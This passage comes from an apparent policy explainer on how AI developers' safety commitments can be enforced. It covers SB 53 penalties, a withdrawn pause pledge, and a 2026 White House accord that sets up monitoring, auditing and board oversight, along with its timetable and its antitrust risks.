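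The maximum penalty is still 13 minutes' revenue. California's attorney general might also seek an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Disobeying an injunction would be contempt of court and would cost the developer much more.

The larger weakness is that the company can rewrite the promise, or drop it just before keeping it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Because it did so openly, a deception claim over its later conduct would be difficult. SB 53 would not have blocked the change even if the pledge had been in the framework the law requires, because a developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

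Penalising broken promises also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, because a framework that never commits the company to stopping is easier to comply with. Legislators could require every framework to contain a stopping rule, and let a company weaken that rule only for models it has not yet started training.

### The White House accord

President Trump also signed the six companies' one-page pledge of 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls to monitor models during training and use, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

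Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

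Anthropic's old pledge specified when the company had to stop, but Anthropic could withdraw it alone. The accord has six signatories and outside auditors, which makes it more awkward for one company to back out, but it does not require anyone to stop. If an auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure it is fixed, and the model can stay in use in the meantime.

The accord could still have some legal effect through deception law. Each company has publicly said it is committed to the controls and audits, so one that advertised an independent audit and never had one would be exposed to a deception claim. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson would be well placed to notice, because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy.

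The Force first met in mid-October. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force also asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. It is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It has 120 days to report, with the deadline falling around the beginning of February 2027.

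The signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards creates an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A joint promise to halt training would probably attract more such suits than a joint promise to hire auditors.

The timetable of 3 December, which covers the auditors and minimum controls, also gives each company until 31 December to form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House statement mentions no penalty for missing these dates.
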